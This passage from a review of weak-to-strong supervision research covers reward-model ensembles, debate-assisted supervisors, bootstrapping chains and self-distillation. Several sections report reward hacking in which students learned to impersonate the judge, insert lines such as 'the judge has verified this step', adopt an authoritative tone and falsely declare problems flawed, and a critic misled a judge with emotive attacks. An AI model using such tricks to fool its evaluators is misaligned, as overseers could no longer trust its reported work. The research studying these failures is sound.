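In the cases so far, the labels were fixed before training, so a shared error appeared in training only as often as it occurred in the data. In reinforcement learning, the student instead produces its own answers and a supervisor scores them. The supervisor is often a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the student may find answers that score well but aren't good. This is called reward hacking. When further training raises the score but lowers the real quality, it is called overoptimization.

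Suppose each of 30 reward models overrates a different quirk by 3 points, and all of them overrate long answers by 1 point. A student trained on one model gains most from that model's quirk. If the developer averages all 30 scores, each quirk adds only 0.1 points, but length still adds 1. If the developer takes the lowest score instead, each quirk adds nothing and length still adds 1. With either ensemble, the student gains most from the error that all the models share.

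*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways of combining scores: averaging them, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty when the reward models disagree. Ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. When the student generated many answers and kept the one with the highest combined score, the researchers saw no overoptimization with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. Averaging still led to overoptimization when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimization completely also required a small penalty for drifting from the original model. That penalty limits how far the student can search, so it can also protect against errors that no reward model in the ensemble detects.

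*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Both kinds did better than individual reward models, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Several forms of it persisted because every member made similar errors.

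*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) helps explain the benefit. It proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward, improvements on one carry over to the other. It also derives how quickly averaging reward models from different training runs helps. But the averaging formula implies that more runs can remove only the errors that vary between runs. If all the runs learn from the same annotators, and those annotators prefer confident answers, the averaged reward model will also score confident answers higher.

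Using more varied supervisors does not always solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a student was trained on school mathematics problems using the average score from four language models, one of which was the student itself. The other three came from different developers and did not change during training. The student's accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's score kept rising. All four models may have shared a weakness, or the student may have exploited one model's weakness and raised that model's score enough to lift the average. Tracking the four scores separately would help distinguish these explanations, since exploiting a shared weakness should raise all four scores, while exploiting one model's weakness should raise mainly that model's score.

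## Whether AI assistance gives the student fewer mistakes to copy

When every supervisor makes the same mistake because none of them knows the relevant fact, a vote can't correct it. An AI assistant might supply that fact, argue for or against an answer, or point out a flaw in a solution. Researchers have often tested whether such help makes a judge more accurate, but few have trained a student on the assisted judgments. Two groups trained students on fixed labels, and two others used reinforcement learning, in which a student can search for wrong answers that its judge accepts.

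### Background notes from a larger model

Sang and colleagues, who found that bagging helped students only slightly, also had a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters assist a supervisor. The supervisor, a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters and no training on the task, judged whether proposed answers to science questions were right.

The supervisor first wrote short background notes on a few questions as examples for the assistant. The assistant then wrote a note for every question, and the supervisor read it before judging the answer. Finally, a 7-billion-parameter student learned from 5,000 of these judgments, half of them "yes" and half "no".

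In a separate experiment, two copies of the assistant debated each answer. One argued that the answer was right and the other that it was wrong, and they revised their arguments over three rounds. After each round, the supervisor read both sides' latest arguments and gave a verdict. The researchers then trained a student on the verdicts from that round.

| Assistance | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy |
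|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Background notes | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background notes, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |
| Debate, one round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, two rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |

The notes raised the supervisor's accuracy by 7.3 points and the student's by 2.2 points. The supervisor improved in four of five school subjects, most of all in chemistry, as one would expect if the notes supplied facts it lacked.

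In a straight-line fit to the six rows, student accuracy rises by a little over a quarter of a point for each point of supervisor accuracy. If nothing else about the student changed, it copied only about a quarter of the mistakes that assistance added or removed. But Sang and colleagues did not publish agreement figures, and from the accuracies alone, the copying rate could be anywhere from zero to 54% without assistance and from zero to 61% with the notes. They also trained no correct-label control for these runs, so PGR and the number of mistakes the student would have made anyway are unknown.

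With about 2,000 test items, each student's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The gain from the notes is probably real, but the other differences are small enough to be noise. The 11 combined runs differed only because of randomness in how the models generate words, so voting removed mostly random mistakes, as bagging does.

Sang and colleagues also taught the student without fine-tuning, by putting five labelled examples in its prompt. Its accuracy was 81.9% with unassisted labels and 82.1% with assisted ones. When the prompt also gave the supervisor's confidence in each label, accuracy was 83.6% with unassisted labels and 84.3% with assisted ones. Five examples give a student little chance to learn its supervisor's errors, so it has little to gain from better labels. The student could evidently do most of the task already, since 5,000 unassisted labels made it only 0.7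 points more accurate than five did.

Debate made the supervisor worse. In one example, the question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was hydrogen. Without the debate, the supervisor rejected this answer and explained that organic molecules are built from carbon. After reading arguments on both sides, it accepted hydrogen. Sang and colleagues suspect that the arguments were too long and complicated for such a small model, and that the assistants argued badly because they had not been trained to follow instructions.

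In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a more general explanation, although they tested only judges and trained no students. They tested five pairings of a stronger critic with a weaker judge, and the critic's comments improved the verdicts in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. The supervisor that changed its judgement about hydrogen seems to have had the same problem.

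### Supervisors trained on debates

A supervisor may make better use of a debate if it has learned which arguments to trust. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. (This is a different Lang from the one who studied expansion.) Two copies of Qwen-14B debated each item for three turns, one for each answer. The researchers attached the transcript to the item and fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen-7B, to predict the correct label from both. Four such supervisors then labelled new items, and a Qwen-14B student learned from the average of their predictions.

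The researchers built this ensemble in two ways. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all four supervisors read the same debates and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In a debate ensemble, each supervisor read its own separately generated debates.

| | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | AnthropicHH (chatbot preferences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted supervisor | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
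| Student of the unassisted supervisor | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| Student of one supervisor trained on debates | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Student of a fine-tuning ensemble | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 49.7% |
| Student of a debate ensemble | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
| Correct-label control | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |
| PGR, unassisted → debate ensemble | 44% → 77% | 51% → 69% | 30% → 57% | 35% → 70% |

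The debate ensemble produced the best student on every task. On the first three tasks, it removed between 37% and 58% of the student's shortfall from the control. The 70% PGR on chatbot preferences means little, because it is based on a gap of two points around 50%, and every model there, including the control, did about as well as guessing.

One supervisor trained on debates improved its student by at most 0.2 points. Adding three more supervisors that had read the same debates helped little. Most of the gain appeared only when each supervisor read different debates, so Lang and colleagues conclude that the variety of arguments matters most. They found no benefit from longer debates, and accuracy fell after the third turn because the debaters lost track of the transcript.

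One-sided arguments didn't help either. When a single model argued for an answer chosen at random, or against the answer an unassisted supervisor preferred, students did about as well as they had without assistance. This makes it unlikely that the extra text alone explains the gain from debate.

But four debates also give the supervisors four samples of a larger model's output, and several samples can help even without any debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with independent sampling using 23 open models. Three copies of a model that read and revised one another's answers over three rounds averaged 84.4% across four tasks. A vote among nine independent answers from the same model, which required the same number of responses, averaged 84.8%. The debaters cooperated and voted, with no judge to persuade, so the result may not apply to Lang and colleagues'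 method. Still, a fair test of that method would compare it with an ensemble whose members read an equal number of independent explanations.

As in Cui and colleagues' study, PGR here includes the improvement in the labels. Lang and colleagues measured every student against the unassisted supervisor, including students that learned from assisted ones, and did not report the assisted supervisors' accuracy. If the debate ensemble's labels on SciQ were 92.0% accurate, PGR measured against them would be 0.6/1.4, or 43%, about the same as without assistance. If they were 92.6% accurate, PGR would be zero, and the student might just be copying the labels.

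### When the assistant and the student are the same model

In both studies, the assistant and the student started as the same model, which was Qwen-7B for Sang and colleagues and Qwen-14B for Lang and colleagues. Assistance can therefore put the student's own mistakes into the labels.

Suppose an unassisted supervisor gets 30 of 100 items wrong. The student's base model gets 12 wrong, 8 of which are among those 30. If the supervisor then accepts every answer from an assistant made from that base model, its labels will contain only the base model's 12 mistakes. The supervisor is now far more accurate, but it can no longer correct the 4 mistakes that only the student made. The student will probably repeat all 12 mistakes, for a copying rate of 100%, although it would have given the same answers without a supervisor.

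An equally accurate assistant from another family might share only 3 of those 12 mistakes. Its labels would then contradict the student's answers on the other 9, and the student could learn from those labels. Because this student would start out with fewer of its supervisor's mistakes, a lower copying rate would not show that it was less prone to simulate its supervisor.

A correct-label control only partly solves this problem, as in the earlier example of the popular myth. Training on correct labels may remove a misconception from the control that the student trained on assisted labels keeps. The comparison would then suggest that the student copied the mistake from the supervisor, when the supervisor got it from the student's base model. Both descriptions are partly true, because the assisted labels did stop the student from unlearning the mistake.

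This doesn't undermine the gains in accuracy, since both groups measured accuracy against correct answers. But the gains may have come about because the assistant put into words what the student already knew, and the labels then trained the student to use that knowledge. If so, the student was mainly learning from itself through the supervisor, and the experiments provide little evidence about how it treats an independent supervisor's mistakes.

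The problem is probably only partial in both studies. Sang and colleagues' assisted supervisor was right on 74.9% of items, well below its student, so it had not simply copied the assistant's judgments. Lang and colleagues trained their supervisors on correct labels, so the supervisors could learn to discount some kinds of bad argument. Neither group measured how often the supervisor's mistakes matched the assistant's. An assistant unrelated to the student would make the results easier to interpret, but a developer who wants the most capable assistant available may well choose the model it is training.

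### From copying labels to finding answers the judge accepts

As the reward-model experiments showed, a student in reinforcement learning can learn to find its judge's mistakes, but it isn't rewarded for reproducing all of them. It gains reward when the judge accepts a wrong answer and loses reward when the judge rejects a right one.

How strongly training favours right answers depends on the difference between two acceptance rates:

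**reward for being right = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted**

A judge might accept every right answer and 2% of ordinary wrong ones, so that being right raises the chance of acceptance by 98 percentage points. Suppose it also accepts 90% of wrong answers that contain the remark "the judge has verified this step". If that remark appears in one of every 1,000 labelled answers, it will have little effect on a student that learns from fixed labels.

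Suppose a student in reinforcement learning solves 60% of its problems and discovers the remark. Without the remark, its average reward is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.608. With it, the average is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. The student would have to solve about 96% of the problems to earn as much without the remark. Once it always uses the remark, a correct answer earns only 0.10 more than a wrong one, so training only weakly favors getting better at the task. The judge hasn't changed and would still do very well on a test of ordinary answers.

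This student has learned one way to fool the supervisor that works on every problem. It does not need to predict the supervisor's label for every item, as a supervisor simulator would. Describing one reliable way to fool the supervisor might take very few bits, whereas describing all its mistakes took thousands in the earlier calculation.

### Training the student against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this kind of exploitation at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The student started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure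 the results.

The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the student's reward was the share of votes in its favour. Averaging votes from a single judge left that judge's systematic errors in place. The student's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed and insert comments written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic in about 90% of its solutions, and by 60% of the way through, in almost all of them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

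Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. The judge's score fell steadily as the student learned to get wrong answers accepted.

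The researchers then added a critic, which was the same model as the student but with a different prompt. The critic read each solution and wrote a short critique, and the judge read both before voting. If the student received a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*, so the critic gained whenever it turned a vote against the solution. Training improved the model in both roles at once.

With the critic, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer, and the student's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing as it had before.

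| Source of the student's reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the gap, measured from the student trained with the judge alone. Other studies measure PGR from the supervisor's accuracy, so the figures are not comparable. Measured from the judge's own score of 66.7%, PGR rises from 56% without the critic to 76% with it.

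The two-point gain at the peak matters less than what happened afterwards, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and would probably train the unaided student for too long. Burns and colleagues' students similarly began to overfit their supervisors' labels partway through training.

Slower training may explain some of the delay in exploitation. To keep training stable with two roles, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the student to solve problems. However, when they matched students and critics from different stages of training, neither role seemed to improve consistently after about 40% of the run. This suggests that the student had stopped finding better ways to win and was not still slowly learning to fool the judge. The results pool three runs without a critic and four with one, but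 correct-answer training had only one run.

In preliminary experiments, critics that stayed fixed during training did no better than the judge alone, so the critic also had to keep learning. The second view would predict this, because a judge with a fixed critic is still a fixed supervisor, and a student can learn what gets past both. Kenton and colleagues cite conflicting evidence from Gould and colleagues, who simulated training by generating many responses and keeping the best. In those tests, a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

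In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further. They hypothesise that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something prevents this. They try to prevent it by training a critic alongside the student.

### Which kinds of help worked

Two changes meant to make the judge's work easier failed to protect it from exploitation by the student. Kenton and colleagues first showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, hoping that a correct solution would help it spot a wrong one. The student exploited this judge even faster, because the judge based its choices on things other than correctness. When they also asked the student to write its solutions in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than before.

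A critic helped more when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. A student trained without a critic quickly exploited this judge. A critic slowed the decline, and letting the student reply to the critic slowed it further. With both, the student became almost as accurate as one trained with a critic and the original judge. The reply had made no difference with the original judge, whose verdicts had stayed reliable without it.

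However, the critic's advice was often poor. With the original judge, its critiques identified steps that the student had skipped, but they also included petty objections to the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, they included invented quotations and false claims that the student had misread the question. In one experiment, the researchers instructed the critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. The judge became less reliable, but the student's accuracy improved about as much as with the usual critic.

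This is less surprising if a correct and clearly explained solution is the student's best response to an aggressive critic, honest or not. At deployment, developers would discard the critic and keep only the student's first answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as training still makes the student's answers more accurate.

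But the critic can only protect against mistakes it detects, and here it shared all its weights with the student, which is an extreme form of the shared-assistant problem. If the model has learned a false theorem, it may use the theorem in a solution and miss the error in its critique, leaving the judge to find it alone. Lack of knowledge did not seem to be the main obstacle on these mathematics problems, though. When the researchers used correct answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. A critic rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge too rarely changed its verdict.

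The experiments also suggest why students exploit a judge's mistakes so easily. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, students trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems, while students trained with the judge alone lost less of their reward. A trick that works on the judge for one problem often works for the next, whereas mathematical skills are more problem-specific. A few exploitable items in a large training set could therefore teach a student a trick it uses everywhere.

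### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic can also fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a student and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The critic in that study learned to attack solutions in harsh and emotive language whether or not they were correct. In one version with two rounds of criticism, it first agreed with the solution and then argued against it in its final reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the student kept getting more accurate.

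A less accurate judge can give the student more reason to be right. Suppose a student solves 70 of 100 problems. A judge that a critic has made far too strict might accept 30% of the right solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. It gives the correct verdict on only 49.5% of solutions, but being right raises the student's chance of acceptance by 25 points. A judge that the student has learned to fool might accept all of the right solutions and 95% of the wrong ones. It gives the correct verdict on 71.5% of solutions, but being right raises the chance of acceptance by only 5 points. The correlation that Kenton and colleagues used is 0.27 for the strict judge and 0.19 for the fooled one, so it ranks the judge that better rewards being right higher.

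The two groups' setups differed in several ways:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard competition problems that the student could not yet solve reliably | Easier problems that the student could largely solve already |
| Student | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with its reasoning cut short to leave room for improvement |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
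| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words |
| Judge's correlation or agreement with the truth | Held up | Fell |
| Student's accuracy | Rose, then levelled off | Rose |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. If a student already solves most of them, its critic will seldom find a real mistake, so the critic can win most easily by exaggerating. On harder problems, the critic has more real mistakes to find and gains more from getting better at finding them.

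The limit on critique length may matter at least as much. In preliminary experiments without a limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long responses. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the student's accuracy then collapsed. The same models and problems could therefore produce either outcome, depending on how much the critic could write. Neither group varied the problems, the judge and the limit separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

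A word limit addresses one known weakness of one judge. Even at 150 words, the critic began to use bold text and emphatic language, and it sometimes dominated the debate. A tighter limit leaves less room both for such tricks and for explaining a subtle flaw. If the critic can't explain the flaw, the judge may accept the solution, and training will then reward the student for the mistake.

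## Whether intermediate models filter mistakes or pass them on

Bootstrapping puts other models between the original supervisor and the student, without changing the supervisor's judgments as critics and background notes do. It is an old idea in AI alignment. People would align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align a more capable one, and so on. Each intermediate model may ignore some of the mistakes in the labels it receives, but it passes on the ones it copies, along with any new ones it makes.

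### Several small steps instead of a large one

Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the largest student. The smallest model, the only one that had learned from correct labels, labelled a set of items for a somewhat larger model to learn from. That model then produced new labels for a still larger one, which labelled items for the largest.

On chess puzzles, training through a chain of intermediate models raised the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for the larger students. With a single step, accuracy levelled off as the gap between supervisor and student grew, but with the chain it kept rising. In preliminary experiments, the chain gave only small gains on language tasks and none on chatbot preferences.

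They attribute the difference to how well single steps worked. On chess, PGR was high when the student was slightly larger than its supervisor and low when it was much larger, so several small steps could replace one large, less effective step. On the other tasks, PGR rose or stayed about the same as the size gap grew, so a large step had no such disadvantage.

This is plausible but incomplete, because a chain can help even when small steps have a lower PGR than a large one. Suppose a supervisor is right on 30% of items, and three larger models would reach 40%, 50% and 60% if trained on correct labels. If each model recovers 30% of the gap between the accuracy of the labels it receives and the accuracy it would reach with correct ones, the students reach 33%, 38.1% and 44.7%, and the chain recovers 49% of the whole gap. At 10% per step, it would still recover 19%. On chatbot preferences,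 single steps usually recovered about 10%, yet the chain didn't help. Either the gain was too small to notice or the later steps recovered less than the first.

Later steps may help less. Unlike an equally accurate model trained on correct labels, an intermediate model has copied many of its mistakes from its supervisor, and the next student will probably copy them easily too.

On language tasks, where smaller students repeated more of their supervisors' mistakes, the intermediate models may also have copied too many mistakes for the extra step to help. Suppose a large student would copy 40% of a small supervisor's mistakes if trained on its labels directly, while a medium-sized student would copy 70%. If the large student instead learns from the medium-sized one and copies 60% of those mistakes, it ends up with 42% of the original mistakes, slightly more than without the intermediate model.

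Burns and colleagues measured agreement between student and supervisor only for single steps. For the chains, they reported accuracy and PGR, so they did not trace any mistake to the model that introduced it.

### The same accuracy from different mistakes

In a hypothetical chain of models, the first supervisor is wrong on 30% of items. Each later model copies 80% of the mistakes in the labels it receives and adds new mistakes on 3% of all items.

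| | Original errors | Errors added along the way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| After one step | 24% | 3% | 27% |
| After two steps | 19.2% | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| After three steps | 15.4% | 7.3% | 22.7% |

A student that learned directly from the first supervisor at the same rates would be wrong on 27% of items. With the chain, the student is 4.3 points more accurate, but the errors that models added more than double and make up about a third of the total. The example assumes that the two kinds of error never overlap. In a real chain, one model might correct an original mistake and a later model might make it again independently.

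Very different chains can produce almost the same accuracies:

| Incoming mistakes copied | New mistakes per step | Total errors after one, two and three steps | Original errors after three steps | Added errors after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% | 27.3%, 24.9%, 22.7% | 21.9% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 3% | 27.0%, 24.6%, 22.7% | 15.4% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 10.8% | 25.8%, 23.7%, 22.7% | 3.8% | 18.9% |

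Halving the first supervisor's error rate would cut the final error rate from 22.7% to 11.7% in the chain that copies 90% of mistakes, but only to 20.8% in the chain that copies 50%. A developer using the second chain should work on improving the intermediate models rather than the first supervisor.

In a long enough chain, the first supervisor's errors disappear. The error rate settles at the rate of new mistakes divided by the share of incoming mistakes that each model avoids, which gives 3%, 15% and 22% for the three chains. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes a similar prediction from earlier research on iterated learning, in which each learner sees only what its predecessor produced. The prediction is that such a chain drifts away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expect. If every model in a chain learned the same myth in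 pretraining, each one could put it back into the labels.

A constant copying rate is also unrealistic. Suppose half of the original errors follow a simple pattern and are always copied, while students copy 60% of the others at each step. The first student still copies 80% of the errors overall, leaving original errors on 24% of items. The next two leave them on 20.4% and 18.2%, so the copying rate rises to 85% and then 89%. It rises because the first step has already removed many of the errors that students were least likely to copy.

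### Chains of newer models

*Trust Functions* tested chains of models on chess puzzles, with each model supervising the next. The chains started with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which solved only 6.9% of puzzles, and ended with a 14-billion-parameter one. In some chains, a small network used each supervisor's internal activations to predict which of the supervisor's moves were right, and kept only the labels it rated most trustworthy.

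| Student size (parameters) | One step from the smallest model | Plain chain | One step, filtered labels | Chain, filtered labels | Correct-label control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.0% | 30.1% | 35.4% | 36.9% | 36.2% |
| 8 billion | 33.7% | 34.2% | 38.0% | 40.1% | 37.0% |
| 14 billion | 38.1% | 39.1% | 44.1% | 48.2% | 40.0% |

The plain chain raised PGR from 69% to 79% for the 4-billion-parameter student, from 89% to 91% for the middle one and from 94% to 97% for the largest. The gain was biggest for the student that had recovered least in a single step, as Burns and colleagues' explanation predicts, though this is only one experiment with three student sizes.

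With filtered labels, the chain's advantage was largest for the largest student, which even beat its control. But training the filter requires correctly labelled puzzles, so this chain had a source of correct information besides its first supervisor. The filter also favoured easier puzzles, which changed the mix of puzzles the students trained on.

The researchers did not trace errors through the chain, and in chess they would first have to decide what counts as an error. When they looked at trusted moves that the dataset marked as wrong, a chess engine often rated those moves higher than the dataset's answers. Replacing the moves with the dataset's answers made students slightly worse. Some of the apparent mistakes that an intermediate model adds may therefore be improvements.

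In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used one intermediate model to study a different kind of failure. The supervisor models judged which of two replies was less harmful, and the final student, Mistral-7B, learned from those judgments. It also learned from people's preferences for helpful replies, which sometimes conflict with harmlessness.

The researchers then looked at the items that the student got right without the conflicting training but wrong with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these items that a correctly trained Mistral-7B judged confidently and correctly, but the original weak model did not. The score measures where the student fails, which is not enough to establish that the student deceives anyone.

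Adding an intermediate model raised accuracy and lowered the deception score, though Yang and colleagues call the effect limited. They suggest that the intermediate model knew some things the original supervisor didn't, which left fewer gaps in supervision. But they calculated the score only from the original weak model and Mistral-7B, so they can't tell which mistakes the intermediate model corrected or introduced. Because the score is a share, it can also fall when the student starts making more mistakes elsewhere.

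### Chains from large models to small ones

Before anyone studied weak-to-strong training, researchers compressing large models into small ones through medium-sized "teacher assistants" worried that errors would accumulate. Son, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants*, warned of an "error avalanche", in which each assistant passes on its predecessor's errors and adds its own.

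In one experiment, a 2-layer image classifier learned from a 10-layer one through a chain of intermediate models. The student classified 44.57% of images correctly with one intermediate model, 45.14% with three, and 44.07% with seven. When each model learned from all the earlier ones instead of just its immediate predecessor, accuracy rose with every addition, from 45.85% to 48.92% to 49.56%. The longer chain therefore reduced accuracy only when each model had a single supervisor.

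Son and colleagues also came closer than the other groups to tracing ordinary mistakes. They measured how often neighbouring models were wrong on the same pictures, and found less overlap when models learned from several predecessors. However, two models can be wrong on the same picture in different ways, and more accurate models make fewer mistakes that could overlap. Overlap between neighbours also doesn't show where in the chain a mistake began. All the models were also trained on the correct labels, unlike an ordinary weak-to-strong student.

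### What a limited intermediate model removes

The theory of how students filter errors suggests why a less capable intermediate model might help. A student trained on unlimited scanned essays with Ana's marks inherits her full squared error of 10, including her handwriting bias. The developer could instead train an intermediate model on typed copies, then train the student on the scans with that model's marks. The intermediate model can't see handwriting, so it passes on only the length bias, and the student's squared error falls to 1.

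But the limitation that removes an original error can also create a new one. If some essays deserve marks for hand-drawn diagrams, the intermediate model can't see those either, so its labels include no marks for them. The final student learns from those labels even though it can see the diagrams.

In this simple setting, adding more intermediate models doesn't help if each can represent everything its predecessor can, because each can then fit its predecessor's labels exactly, including the mistakes. But real networks learn some patterns more slowly than others, so later steps may still remove some mistakes.

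### Repeated self-distillation

Even a chain of identical models can filter errors. In self-distillation, a model trains a new copy with the same architecture, and the copy can then train another. Ridge regression, the linear method with a penalty on large coefficients, shows how this works. It multiplies each pattern in the labels by

s²/(s² + λ)

where *s* measures how strongly the pattern varies in the training data and λ is the penalty. If each copy learns only from the previous model's answers, every round multiplies the pattern by this factor again.

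Suppose the labels contain a true pattern and an unrelated error, both of strength 1. The factor is 0.9 for the true pattern and 0.5 for the error.

| Rounds of self-distillation | True pattern | Error | Squared error of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

After the first two rounds, which mostly remove the error, later rounds mostly remove the true pattern. Mobahi and colleagues proved that, in general, a few rounds of self-distillation without the original labels help and further rounds hurt. If the error were a bias towards long answers, and length varied as strongly as the true pattern, the bias would fade no faster than that pattern.

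Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, mixed the original labels back in at every round of self-distillation. With the best mixture each time, more rounds never hurt. Under favourable conditions, many rounds, compared with one, can reduce avoidable error by a factor as large as the number of input features. On real regression tasks, repeated self-distillation cut squared error by up to 47%. But the theory assumes mistakes in the labels are random, and the gains come mainly from averaging out that randomness. Pareek and colleagues measured total error, so their results don't show what happens to a supervisor's systematic mistakes.

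Jeong and Chung (2024) show in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* that, for classification, self-distillation averages the labels of similar items. If seven of ten similar cat pictures are labelled "cat" and three are labelled "dog", averaging favours "cat" for all ten. They derive conditions under which enough rounds lead to perfect accuracy on new items. With too many rounds, the averaging spreads across classes and accuracy falls. They did not trace errors from round to round either.

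The same averaging can spread a systematic mistake. If a supervisor labels seven of ten foxes as dogs, the student may call all ten dogs. The supervisor labelled the other three correctly, but the student gets them wrong by generalising the supervisor's mistake. An item-by-item comparison that counts these three as the student's own errors would understate the harm the supervisor caused.

### Following a trait through many generations

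Two groups avoided some of this ambiguity by training a known trait into the first model, so they knew where it came from. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a preference for owls. Each copy then wrote number sequences, and a filter removed any output that contained words. A fresh copy of the original model learned from the remaining sequences and wrote its own, which were filtered and passed to another fresh copy.

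The first models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. After one step, the rate averaged 55.6% across three chains, and after ten it was still 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. If every step had kept only 55.6% of the preference, less than 1% would have remained after ten. The switch from text about owls to numbers probably caused part of the initial drop, but the losses also kept shrinking in later steps.

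When Vo and colleagues removed the model's default system prompt (its standing instructions), the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activations still showed part of the change caused by the owl training. A chain can therefore appear to have lost a trait that it would show in another context. The researchers chose two of the three chains because the first models in those chains produced plenty of usable number sequences, so the preference might fade faster in a typical chain.

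*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) followed seven traits, including flattery and superstitious optimism, over repeated rounds of finetuning. When each round started again from the original model and trained it on its predecessor's text, the traits mostly faded or held steady. In one set of 270 runs, only 12 strengthened a trait substantially. When each round instead continued from the previous model and trained it to prefer its own answers over the original model's, the traits reliably grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme. Bootstrapping is closer to the first, safer procedure, because each step starts with a new pretrained model.

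None of these traits is a mistake on a task with correct answers. Such a mistake might fade faster than a harmless preference for owls, because correct knowledge can contradict it. Both groups also used the same starting model throughout each chain. Earlier experiments suggest that a preference hidden in number sequences usually passes only between models that share a starting point or behave alike, so the preference for owls might not have passed to a larger model even in one step.

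## Experiments that could tell truth from a better copy

Most of the experiments measured students' accuracy, and few traced students' errors to their supervisors. Six tests could do this. All need a task with known correct answers, preferably with four or more options, so that two models seldom pick the same wrong option by chance. Researchers would train some students on a single supervisor's labels and others on a strengthened supervisor's. For each kind of student, they would also train a control on correct labels. They would save every model's answers to a test set that no student has seen.

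No published study appears to have run any of these tests in full on a strengthened supervisor. Several have run parts of them on single supervisors, and their results show where the tests can mislead. The three views predict different outcomes:

| Test | If a better supervisor is harder to imitate | If the student learns the better supervisor instead | If it depends on which mistakes remain |
|---|---|---|---|
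| Crossed supervisors | The student repeats fewer mistakes peculiar to its supervisor | It repeats as large a share as before | The share falls only if strengthening removed mistakes that are easy to learn |
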